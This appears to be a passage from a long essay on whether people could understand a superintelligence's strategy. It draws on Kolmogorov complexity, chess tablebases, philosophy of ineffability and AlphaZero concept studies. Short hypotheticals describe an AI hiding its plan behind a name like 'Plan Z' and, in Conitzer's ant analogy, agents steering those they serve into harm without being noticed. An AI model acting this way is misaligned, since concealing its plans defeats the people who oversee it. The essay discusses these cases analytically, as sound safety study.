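Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Suppose English had a word, "stockfishly", meaning "exactly as Stockfish would". The sentence "it plays stockfishly" would then describe the whole policy in three words. But someone who didn't have Stockfish would need a definition of "stockfishly", and that definition would have to contain the program.

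The *invariance theorem* puts a limit on how much a change of language can save. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *C* such that, for every object *x*,

|K₁(*x*) − K₂(*x*)| ≤ *C*,

where K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* in each language. Grünwald and Vitányi prove it with a compiler, which is a program that translates from one language to another.

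1. Take the shortest program for *x* in Java.
2. Put in front of it a compiler, written in the language LISP, that translates Java into LISP.
3. The two together make a LISP program that prints *x*.
4. So the shortest LISP program is longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler.
5. The same argument works with the languages exchanged, and neither compiler depends on *x*.

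The constant hardly matters for very large objects, but for small ones it can be larger than all the other terms combined. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that the theorem sets no upper limit on the constant, which makes a serious difference for short strings.

People's descriptions are short strings. A refrigeration engineer could explain an air conditioner to a colleague in a paragraph. To explain it to the 11th-century householder, she would first have to write a primer on gases and electricity, which corresponds to the compiler and would be many times longer than the paragraph. The householder would need only that one primer to follow short descriptions of refrigerators and heat pumps as well.

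The comparison is limited because the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. The theorem shows that a fixed-length translation always exists between two programming languages, but not that a person could learn to think in the new terms.

How usable a description is depends on its length, the work needed to unpack it, and the vocabulary it assumes. Kolmogorov complexity measures only length. A superintelligence's strategy might have a short description that people still couldn't use, because unpacking it would take too much work or it assumes vocabulary they lack.

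### Perfect play in chess endings

Chess endings show all three costs in a case where the best strategy is already known. An *endgame tablebase* is a file that records the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. Computers build it by working backwards from checkmate.

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is checkmated.
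3. Mark those in which White can reach one of these positions in a single move.
4. Mark those in which every move by Black leads to a position marked in step 3.
5. Keep alternating in this way, one move further from mate each time, until no new positions turn up.
6. Do the same for Black's wins. Whatever remains is a draw.

The positions in the chess endgame of king and queen against king are few enough to count by hand. Because the board is symmetrical, we need to consider only ten squares for the black king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the white king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 positions. Each extra piece multiplies the number by roughly 60. With seven pieces there are about 424 trillion positions, and the most compact complete tablebase takes up 18.4 terabytes. With eight there are about 38 quadrillion, and nobody has yet worked them all out.

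The seven-piece file uses only about a third of a bit per position, so the results are highly regular. The software uses this regularity to save disk space, but what is left is still too much for a player to memorise.

The tablebases contain wins longer than anyone had suspected. Against the best defence, the longest takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. The tablebases also show that two bishops generally beat a lone knight, though it can take them 78 moves. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defensive set-up that they thought would let the knight hold out.

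The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the longest six-piece endgame wins and called it "an eerie experience". He thought a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

His reaction shows why length alone is a poor test. Those wins have very short descriptions, since "always play the move that leads to the quickest mate" covers all of them, and a few pages of code are enough to generate the table. What the grandmaster lacks is a set of ideas that connects one move to the next. (For the same reason, he could not tell a friend what White was up to at move 100.)

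Experts can fail to win shorter endings too. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, the narrator recalls offering ten dollars at an American tournament to anyone who could win a difficult position with king and queen against king and rook, while a computer defended using the tablebase. A young man staked a dollar and fetched Artur Yusupov, one of the strongest grandmasters in the world. Yusupov could not win within the 50 moves the rules allowed, although perfect play never needs more than 35. This is a single anecdote, but any win within 50 moves would have counted, even if it was not the fastest.

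Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a tablebase for this ending in 1977, and it became an important example for the AI researcher Donald Michie. Michie (1985) explains in *Human Window on the World* that Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he had his machine work out what to do in each of four million positions and store the answers in a table. Michie wanted programs that people could follow, but a person can't remember four million answers or search millions of positions. He used the term *human window* for the region between these extremes, where a program needs little enough memory and calculation for a person to do what it does.

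| Description of perfect play with seven pieces | Length | Work to get a move | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablebase | 18.4 terabytes | One look-up | How to read the table |
| Program that builds the tablebase | A few pages of code | A very long run on a powerful computer | How to run a program |
| Rules inside the human window | A few pages of text | A few minutes of thought | The concepts of a trained player |

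The last row is an aim rather than an achievement, since no such rules exist for the seven-piece endings as a whole.

A tablebase also shows that a correct description can explain very little. In John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, apply the same idea to chess endings, using the trade-off between memory and calculation. A clerk who looked up each move in a tablebase would play perfectly without learning why the moves worked. In their view, Michie's window hints at what a machine's internal representations would need to be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

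People have had some success in finding rules that fit the window, though *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*, from the computer scientist Ivan Bratko's group, reports that extracting knowledge from tablebases had proved extremely difficult for both people and programs. The group combined a specialised search with a form of machine learning in which an expert gives reasons for particular examples, and used this to produce teaching material for king, bishop and knight against king, an ending that many good players find hard. The central idea is to drive the lone king into a corner of the colour that the bishop controls. A player who follows that advice can still win, though it may take more moves than the tablebase would need.

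The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on detailed study of tablebases. Practical players have occasionally benefited too. *A Database as a Second* describes a game between Jan Timman and Jon Speelman at Linares in 1992, which was adjourned in a position that could lead to the ending with two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won, although such databases had had little effect on grandmaster play in general.

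These results do not establish that every ending has rules short enough for a person to use. The bishop and knight ending takes at most 33 moves to win, and nobody appears to have produced comparable advice for the 549-move win. Perhaps the right concepts exist and no one has found them, or perhaps any working set of rules would need thousands of exceptions. A failed search cannot show which is true, because no general method can find the shortest description.

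Chess tablebases are evidence for the argument from missing concepts, because their winning strategies can baffle experts who know every rule of the game. This evidence is limited to particular tasks, though. Grandmasters cannot explain the longest wins, but they can check the result with the tablebase and predict that the stronger side will eventually give mate.

### More properties than descriptions

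*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues from mathematics alone that a neural network could contain distinctions that no description can capture. The paper starts from the network's internal state, which is the list of numbers the network calculates at one stage of processing an input. It treats any set of possible states as a "property". The states in which the model is representing Paris would form one property, and an arbitrary scattering of unrelated states would form another.

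1. Every description is a finite string of symbols, whether it uses words, mathematics or code.
2. All finite strings can go in one numbered list: first the shortest, then the next shortest, and so on.
3. So the properties that have descriptions can also go in a numbered list.
4. Treat the numbers in the network as continuous, so that there are infinitely many possible states.
5. By a theorem of Georg Cantor's, no numbered list can include every set of those states.
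6. So some properties have no finite description.

Cantor's proof constructs a new property by going through an endless sequence of different states one at a time. The new property includes the first state exactly when the first property on the list leaves it out, includes the second state exactly when the second property leaves it out, and so on. It therefore disagrees with every property on the list about at least one state, so it cannot be on the list.

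The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about AI. The same reasoning proves that an ideal thermometer with a continuous scale has more sets of possible readings than there are finite descriptions. That doesn't mean the thermometer's behaviour involves distinctions that English cannot express, because those sets play no part in how it works.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are of this kind. They reserve the word "representation" for an internal structure that reliably tracks some regularity and contributes to the model's calculations. Their theorem covers all properties, and they leave open which ones a trained model uses.

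They also acknowledge that real networks are finite. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so a network has a finite number *N* of possible states and 2^*N* properties. If a state consists of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, *N* is 2^64,000. Each property still has a finite description, since in principle someone could list the states that belong to it. Typical properties have long descriptions, as the counting argument already showed for typical policies, but the argument has the same weakness here because the properties that a model uses are not typical.

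Any distinction that a network calculates has a much shorter description than a list of states. One such description might be "run the network as far as layer 20, multiply that layer's 4,000 numbers by these 4,000 weights, add the results, and check whether the total exceeds 3." With 16-bit weights, this takes about 8 kilobytes. It identifies the distinction exactly, but a reader might have no idea what the distinction is about.

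Pierucci and colleagues call these two achievements designation and interpretation. Researchers could locate a structure in a model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, and still be unable to put its meaning into words. Pierucci and colleagues call such a structure a *xeno-representation* if people have no adequate concept for what it distinguishes. Whether trained models contain any is, in their words, "an empirical question", which researchers can answer only by looking inside the models.

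Their examples are hypothetical, and some would be easy to describe. One imagined structure makes distant words in a text more likely to share a spelling feature, which is odd but can be described in a sentence. Another responds to certain musical passages, number sequences and sentence structures that no known concept connects. If researchers found something like the second, they would still have to work out whether people lacked the concept or just hadn't thought of it yet.

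## Are there ideas that human language cannot express?

Long before neural networks existed, philosophers asked whether people can fill any gap in their language with enough effort, or whether there could be concepts they can never form. An idea can be missing from someone's language for at least four reasons.

- There is no word for it yet. English has no single word for a sibling of one's own sex, while Burushaski, a language of Pakistan, has *cho*. An English speaker who needs such a word can borrow that one or make one up.
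- There is no concept for it yet. The 11th-century householder would get nothing from the word "refrigerant" without some lessons about gases.
- The thought is too long to hold in mind. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the exact distance between every grain of sand on earth and every other grain. With about 10^24 grains there are some 5 × 10^47 distances. Anyone could state one of them, but nobody will ever state them all.
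- People could never acquire the concept, whatever help they got. Nobody can give an example, because describing the idea would express it. Hofweber borrows one from another species instead: a honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece.

Hofweber calls the sand example "de facto ineffable", and calls an idea "completely ineffable" if people could not think or say it even with unlimited time and memory. Both differ from ignorance. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on 18 February 1923 was odd or even, yet "it was odd" still states one of the two possibilities. As Hofweber (2021) points out, ineffability is worse than ignorance in this respect, because a person must be able to think something in order to know it. A safety engineer could list an unlikely danger as a guess, but she could not even guess at a completely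 ineffable one.

### Can every language express every thought?

In the 1970s, the philosopher and linguist Jerrold Katz proposed the *effability* thesis, that every proposition can be expressed by some sentence in every natural language. A proposition is what a sentence asserts, so "snow is white" and its French translation express the same one. Katz also stated a weaker thesis, *translatability*, that whatever people can say in one human language they can say in any other.

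*Universals in semantics* (von Fintel and Matthewson, 2008) reviews attempts to test whether anything said in one language can be translated into any other. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a jungle language with no way to translate "neutrinos lack mass". Katz replied that its speakers had only a temporary gap in their vocabulary, since Quine himself expected them to coin words when asked. The linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no word for "most", but he also recorded a Pirahã sentence for "we ate most of the fish", which says roughly that they ate a bigness of fish and left a smallness. The sentence is clumsy, but it seems to convey the fact.

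Other cases are harder. The Burushaski word *cho* means a same-sex sibling, so a narrator could mention her *cho* and reveal only on the last page that both of them are women. An English translator would have to reveal the sex early with "sister" or use "sibling", which might hint that the narrator is hiding something. Edward Keenan found Hebrew sentences for which no English sentence both asserts the same thing and takes the same things for granted. Von Fintel and Matthewson conclude that translatability fails in its strongest form. They think a weaker version, limited to the bare facts that make a sentence true, is reasonable, but they do not know how to state it precisely. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* defends effability more confidently, arguing that one counterexample would refute it but nobody has yet produced one that works.

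The disagreement is mostly about what a translation has to preserve. If a translation spoils a surprise ending, the translator can explain in a footnote how the original worked, and it is hard to see how this kind of loss could conceal a dangerous plan. The larger problem is that comparing human languages only tests whether one can express what another can. If every human mind lacked some concept, every human language would lack it too, and translating between them would not reveal that it was missing.

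John Searle's *principle of expressibility*, from his 1969 book *Speech Acts*, is that whatever can be meant can be said. If a language has no way to express what a speaker means, the speaker can, in principle, add one. The principle covers only what the speaker can already mean, so it deals with missing words but not missing concepts. If the speaker were a superintelligence, the principle would imply that some possible language could express its plan, though a human listener might still be unable to follow it.

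### From universal computation to universal understanding

The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim, that people can understand anything that any being can understand. He makes it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* opens with the passage. His argument has four steps.

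1. If something is beyond human understanding, either people lack the speed and memory for it or they lack some ability of a different kind.
2. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with pencils and computers, because brains and computers are already universal.
3. To say that people lack some other ability is to say that part of the world is not explicable, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.
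4. So nothing that can be understood is beyond people.

"Universal" in step 2 is a term from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal machine can run any program, and so can a person with enough paper. A person could therefore carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning by hand.

But someone can carry out a calculation without understanding it, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. One participant in the discussion said that with an endless notebook he could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, but would still have nothing to say about the result. The function can be defined in three lines, yet that value has more digits than could fit in the universe. Another participant wrote that in kindergarten he could have learned to perform every operation of Boolean logic by manipulating symbols, but he would not have known why he was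 doing it, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

Some philosophers answer Searle's Chinese room argument by saying that the man, the rule book and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself can't tell whether he has just handed out a recipe or a threat. People who worked through a superintelligence's plan on paper could likewise follow every step without understanding the plan.

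A defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch does not equate computing with understanding. Deutsch does allow that there could be several levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that people reached them all in one jump. Separating computing from understanding avoids Searle's objection, but then the universality of computers no longer supports the conclusion. The argument then depends on step 3, which is weak because a limit on one kind of mind does not make anything supernatural. The Greek economic crisis was an ordinary event even though no bee could grasp it. Deutsch would presumably reply that bees cannot explain anything, while people have crossed a threshold beyond which they can explain everything. That may be true, but the argument needs to show it rather than assume it.

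Deutsch also guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, as people are, and so would differ from them only in speed and memory. That difference could still decide a contest, since being able to understand a plan doesn't help someone who can't do so before it takes effect.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

The usual reply to Rees is that people have a general language and chimpanzees don't. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* supports this reply by denying that a language could express some propositions but not others. If that is right, a superintelligence's language could not express more than ours can, so the step from people to superintelligences would differ from the step from chimpanzees to people.

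But a speaker may not understand everything that others can say in the same language. Thomas Nagel made this point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They speak a language but could never come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Nagel then asks us to imagine beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of these people. His example shows that people can speak a language and still be unable to understand some ideas. It does not show that normal adults have such a limit, and a defender of Deutsch could say that the people in the example only lack memory and patience.

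No human can give an example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so the computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses a more distant species. He imagines humans who serve ants and enjoy killing anteaters on their behalf. In one story, the humans start breeding anteaters so that they can kill more of them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no way to understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer admits that the analogy fails in several ways. Ants, for example, have no language in which to ask questions, which is the advantage people are supposed to have. But in a later story the humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, and still cannot explain infectious disease. Being able to communicate some things therefore doesn't guarantee being able to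 communicate the rest.

### What no teacher could convey

Several philosophers have given names to permanent limits on the mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor called a mind *epistemically bounded* if its make-up limits the thoughts it can have or the problems it can solve. Colin McGinn uses the term *cognitive closure*, by which a kind of mind is closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever let it grasp that property. McGinn used the idea to explain why philosophers make so little progress. Hofweber notes that it is unclear whether McGinn meant a limit on what people can represent or on what they can understand.

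The main reason to expect that human language cannot express some ideas is that human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized objects, such as food and predators. It would be surprising if such minds were suited to every fact about the universe. However, people have also developed a theory of atoms, which are very different from those objects, so the conditions in which a mind evolved are a poor guide to what it can come to understand. Hofweber adds that if people could express every fact, the range of human thought would exactly match the range of reality, and that this match would need an explanation.

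Hofweber proposes an *incommunicability test* to distinguish truths that people can never think from truths they have missed through bad luck. He imagines an alien that has mastered English and can think some truth that people cannot. If the alien could not convey that truth to people however hard it tried, the truth is beyond them in principle.

Many apparent limits fail this test. If people have never encountered some distant object, the alien can give them a name for it, which they can use as they use "Socrates" for a man none of them has met. The alien might even give them a word for an unfamiliar property. They could then say that a thing has the property, though they might not understand what they were saying. Hofweber shows how this can go too far. If the alien names a whole proposition "Bob", people can express it by saying "Bob is true", but only in a thin sense. A superintelligence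 could likewise call its plan "Plan Z", and "Plan Z will succeed" would be a true English sentence from which nobody could learn what the plan was.

Hofweber thinks the real worry is missing structure. The sentence "The glass broke because it fell" uses "because" to connect two facts. A creature whose thoughts all had the form "this thing has that property" could not have this thought, however many new names it learned. Human thought may lack other structures in the same way.

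Hofweber suggests a comparison with whole numbers to explain why nobody encounters inexpressible facts, if there are any. Someone who knew only the integers could add, subtract and multiply them forever without reaching a fraction, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two integers. Human concepts may be closed in the same way. When people can represent an event, they can generally represent its cause, and when they can represent a fact, they can generally represent its explanation. Inexpressible facts might then be everywhere without ever being the answer to an ordinary question.

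Hofweber ultimately concludes that human language can express every fact, and his argument rests on grammar. "My daughter wants a unicorn" implies that she wants something, even though there are no unicorns, so "something" doesn't always refer to a thing that exists. If talk of facts works like this, "every fact can be expressed" only generalises over sentences that people already have, and each of those is expressible. He grants that this may look like a mere trick. Krasimira Filcheva, whose dissertation he helped direct, argues more directly in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations* (2017) that the idea of truths whose structure people could never represent is incoherent. But Hofweber allows people unlimited time and memory, and he counts a truth as expressible even if they don't understand it.

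### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) doubted that anyone could make sense of a wholly alien language. A *conceptual scheme* is a system of concepts that people use to sort their experience. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the metaphysics of Hopi was so foreign that nobody could "calibrate" it with English, but Davidson noted that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

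1. A wholly different scheme would belong to a language that people could not translate at all.
2. To count as a language, it would have to either organise the world or fit the evidence.
3. To organise a closet, someone has to arrange the things in it. A language that organised the world would have to pick out things much as ours does, so people could translate some of it.
4. To fit all possible evidence is just to be true. So the alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
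5. People understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by way of translation. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.
6. So nobody can give a clear sense to "largely true but untranslatable".

Davidson considers a way round this. Perhaps people could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If he told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian. (The same doubt could arise if one AI offered an English summary of another AI's plan.)

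Step 5 is the most disputed. Nagel objected that Davidson's argument reduces what exists to what people can conceive. A philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that there are no truths beyond their language. Davidson's argument more securely establishes that people would never be in a position to *judge* that someone had a wholly alien scheme.

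Davidson doesn't rule out partial failures of translation. To interpret anyone, he argues, we have to assume that they are right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", we conclude that he uses the word differently, because we can see that he is right about the rest of the scene. One language may have a simple term with no match in another, and people can say clearly where the translation fails as long as most of it works. Davidson's argument also sets no limit on how long a translation might be. Language models already converse in English, so total failure of translation isn't the relevant case for them. For a superintelligence that had learned English, the open questions would be whether some of its terms had no English match and how long the translations would be, and Davidson's argument doesn't settle either.

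### Could an AI explain its goals?

The two sides argued at length on LessWrong about whether an advanced AI could explain what it wanted. One participant thought that even a benevolent AI would fail unless it first made people smarter. He argued that fish cannot comprehend chimpanzees and chimpanzees cannot comprehend people, and he saw no reason why people should be able to comprehend an advanced AI.

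Others pointed out that more intelligent creatures are also better at communicating. A fish can explain nothing to an amoeba, but people can convey simple wishes to a dog, so a superintelligence might be extremely good at making itself understood. One proposed a test in which the AI explains its values and then writes thousand-word descriptions of several possible futures, which a person tries to rank as the AI would. The proposer expected to do much better after the explanation than before it, and did not expect a chimpanzee to improve at all. The pessimist doubted that the AI could write such descriptions. The test is still good because it measures whether someone can use an explanation rather than whether they feel they understand it.

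Another participant tried to prove that no AI could have untranslatable thoughts.

1. Divide the AI's sentences into those with an English translation and those without.
2. Translation carries over: if A translates into B and B into C, then A translates into C.
3. The AI must learn language from people, or from earlier versions of itself.
4. So it starts with translatable sentences only.
5. If it could explain an untranslatable sentence to itself using translatable ones, it could explain it to people in the same way.
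6. So it could never learn an untranslatable sentence.

A critic disputed both premises. The critic argued that new words often come from pointing at a pattern rather than from definitions, as when a child learns "red", and that an AI could notice patterns nobody had ever named. The critic also argued that translating through successive levels of new concepts works only for someone with unlimited memory. If an explanation passes through 100 levels and each makes it 1,000 times longer, it ends up 10^300 times as long. The critic imagined that the simplest explanation of one such word might be 10^20 recordings of 1,000 hours each, which would take nearly a billion times the age of the universe to play.

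The proof set no limit on length, so the AI could write novels or spend centuries reshaping human culture to make itself clear. Its author and the critic then found that they had mostly been disagreeing about the words "language" and "translate". The pessimist remained unconvinced.

Another suggestion is that a thought could be inaccessible just because it is long, even if it needs no unattainable concept. Suppose an idea takes 100,000 pages to write down, no shorter version exists, and nobody can understand any page without holding most of the others in mind. Writing it down would not help, because the reader can look at only a little of it at a time. A participant who disagreed said that he had understood *Moby-Dick* even though he couldn't recite it from memory. But a reader can follow a novel chapter by chapter. Nobody in the exchange had an example of an idea that could not be broken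 up in this way.

The proof's author also conceded that an AI's final goals would be no harder to communicate than people's, because final goals don't seem to allow for much complexity. The critic agreed that an AI's goal could be simple, and gave the example of maximising the number of paperclips. But the author said "forget about it" when it came to communicating the intermediate goals that would make up the AI's strategy.

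### Experiences, theories and strategies

Someone who says "words are not enough to tell you how glad I am" can still say that they are very glad. Hofweber observes that the words can't make the listener feel that gladness. Language may be unable to convey an experience in this sense, but people don't need to share an agent's feelings to predict what it will do. A theory is different, because people have to understand it before they can use it or check it themselves.

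A strategy contains actions and a reason to think they will work. The actions, such as buying or building something or sending a message, are usually easy to state, at least one at a time. The householder could have described every pipe in the air conditioner, but he couldn't state why anyone would want an air conditioner.

If Katz, Searle and Deutsch are right, people could eventually express the reason as well. A superintelligence that wanted to be understood could coin the words and teach the concepts. But their arguments don't imply that people could find the strategy by themselves, understand it in time, or get help from an AI that preferred to keep it secret.

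If Fodor and McGinn are right, people might watch everything an AI does and never be able to learn why its strategy worked. Hofweber's comparison with the integers gives a reason to think this is less likely for the disasters people worry about most. People can describe a blackout or an epidemic, and if human concepts are closed under causes, they can also describe what causes one, though the description might be too long to use.

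Davidson's argument suggests that any gaps in what language can express would be local. To recognise an agent's behaviour as a strategy, people must be able to make sense of much of what it believes and wants. But a local gap could still matter, for example if it covered the step that makes the strategy dangerous.

One of Conitzer's stories uses humans and ants to illustrate what would happen if people allowed an AI only those actions they could recognise. The humans may study whatever they like, but may only do things an ant could make sense of. When a fungus strikes, they identify it and turn infected ants away from the colony, for reasons no ant could grasp. They may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that the rule might not even keep the ants safe. The humans could steer ants towards an anteater for the pleasure of killing it at the last moment,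 and to the ants this would look like any other change of direction.

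## Can people learn what superhuman systems know?

Some gaps in ability are too wide for explanation, as between people and ants, but chess players can study the games of a machine that beats them. In 1988 Donald Michie, who devised the idea of the human window, set three standards for programs that learn from examples. A program meets the *weak* standard if it does better on new cases after seeing old ones. It meets the *strong* standard if it can also express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules. The *ultra-strong* standard also requires that people can understand those rules and apply them without a computer's help.

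The self-taught AlphaZero easily meets the weak standard, but it produces no rules. Anyone who wants to learn from it has to study its games or look inside its network.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in about twenty layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether these activations encoded ideas that chess players already had.

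They started with concepts that ordinary software can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, and tested it on 30,000 positions. If the probe predicts the concept well, the activation encodes the concept in a form that is easy to extract.

Control probes given the raw board, or activations from an untrained network, generally did poorly. For many concepts, including whether a king is in check and whether a player can capture the enemy queen, the probes on AlphaZero's activations began to succeed after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero had therefore developed something close to these concepts without seeing any human games.

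So a superhuman system can share many of our concepts even if nobody taught it any. But a linear probe can find only a concept that somebody has defined, and even a hundred successful probes would not show how much else the network contains. McGrath and colleagues call their results "far from a complete understanding". They also found that AlphaZero's activations came to match Stockfish's measure of threats, then matched it less well as AlphaZero grew stronger. Perhaps the network had replaced that measure with a better one, or held the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

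### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people might lack by starting from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task, and they look for it as a list of weights, much like a probe. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

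1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that are 75 Elo points apart, and keep the positions in which they prefer different moves. What separates the two versions is something AlphaZero learned late.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with worse lines that the search rejected.
3. Look for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step, so that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻. Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add". Favour a list in which most weights are zero.
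4. Find other positions in which the same weights separate the good line from the bad ones. These are the concept's examples.
5. Train an early version of AlphaZero on some of the examples. Keep the concept if this student then does better on the rest.
6. Keep the concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games capture it better than activations from human games do.

A toy case shows how step 3 works. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, which were (5, 2, 7) after the good move and (1, 2, 9) after the bad one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they qualify. The weights (0, 0, 1) give 7 and 9, so they do not. The real activations had 16,384 numbers, and each concept had to hold along whole lines of play. (For plans that aim to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

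The student in step 5 had to be a version that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's examples. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

Fifty rounds of training on a small set of examples of the surviving concepts brought the student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

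Schut and colleagues then recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

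| Grandmaster (names withheld) | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Luck alone would rarely produce a rise that large if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, but the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

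In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to a square where a black pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the natural one. The detour draws the pawn forward, which leaves Black's king less safe, and in one line this makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two out of four afterwards.

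Provoking a pawn like this is an old trick, as Schut and colleagues point out, but AlphaZero may use it in a new way. They suspect that human players approach a position with fixed ideas about what matters, such as getting the king to safety early, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board.

The training did not always work. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. Before the training, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept. Afterwards, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

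The grandmasters learned these concepts from examples, without definitions. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues write that it is difficult to label the concepts "without oversimplifying them". Their rough label for one is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too vague to help a club player choose a move. So the experiment partly meets the practical half of Michie's ultra-strong standard, that people can use what the machine learned, but not the requirement for explicit symbols.

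The filters make it hard to generalise from this success. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn quickly from examples, then found that very strong players could learn some of them too. People may also be able to learn the concepts that were dropped, since the researchers expected many of the candidates to be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. But nobody tried to teach them to a grandmaster, so the study gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The search was also limited to concepts that a weighted sum can express, and to one concept per plan.

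Some of AlphaZero's strength comes from examining more positions than a person could, even a person who understood all of its ideas. Schut and colleagues set this part aside because it isn't knowledge that anyone could teach.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Go players have been through an unplanned experiment much larger than the one with four grandmasters and a few dozen puzzles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated that a human player would have made that move about one time in 10,000.

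A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a Go rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower should win about 6 of 10,000 games. This estimate is an extrapolation, because a program that strong can get a meaningful rating only by playing other programs.

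Human players improved once they could study with such programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises the evidence. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of the same kind came out. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

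Something else could have caused the rise, so Shin and colleagues looked at Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs. Those players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

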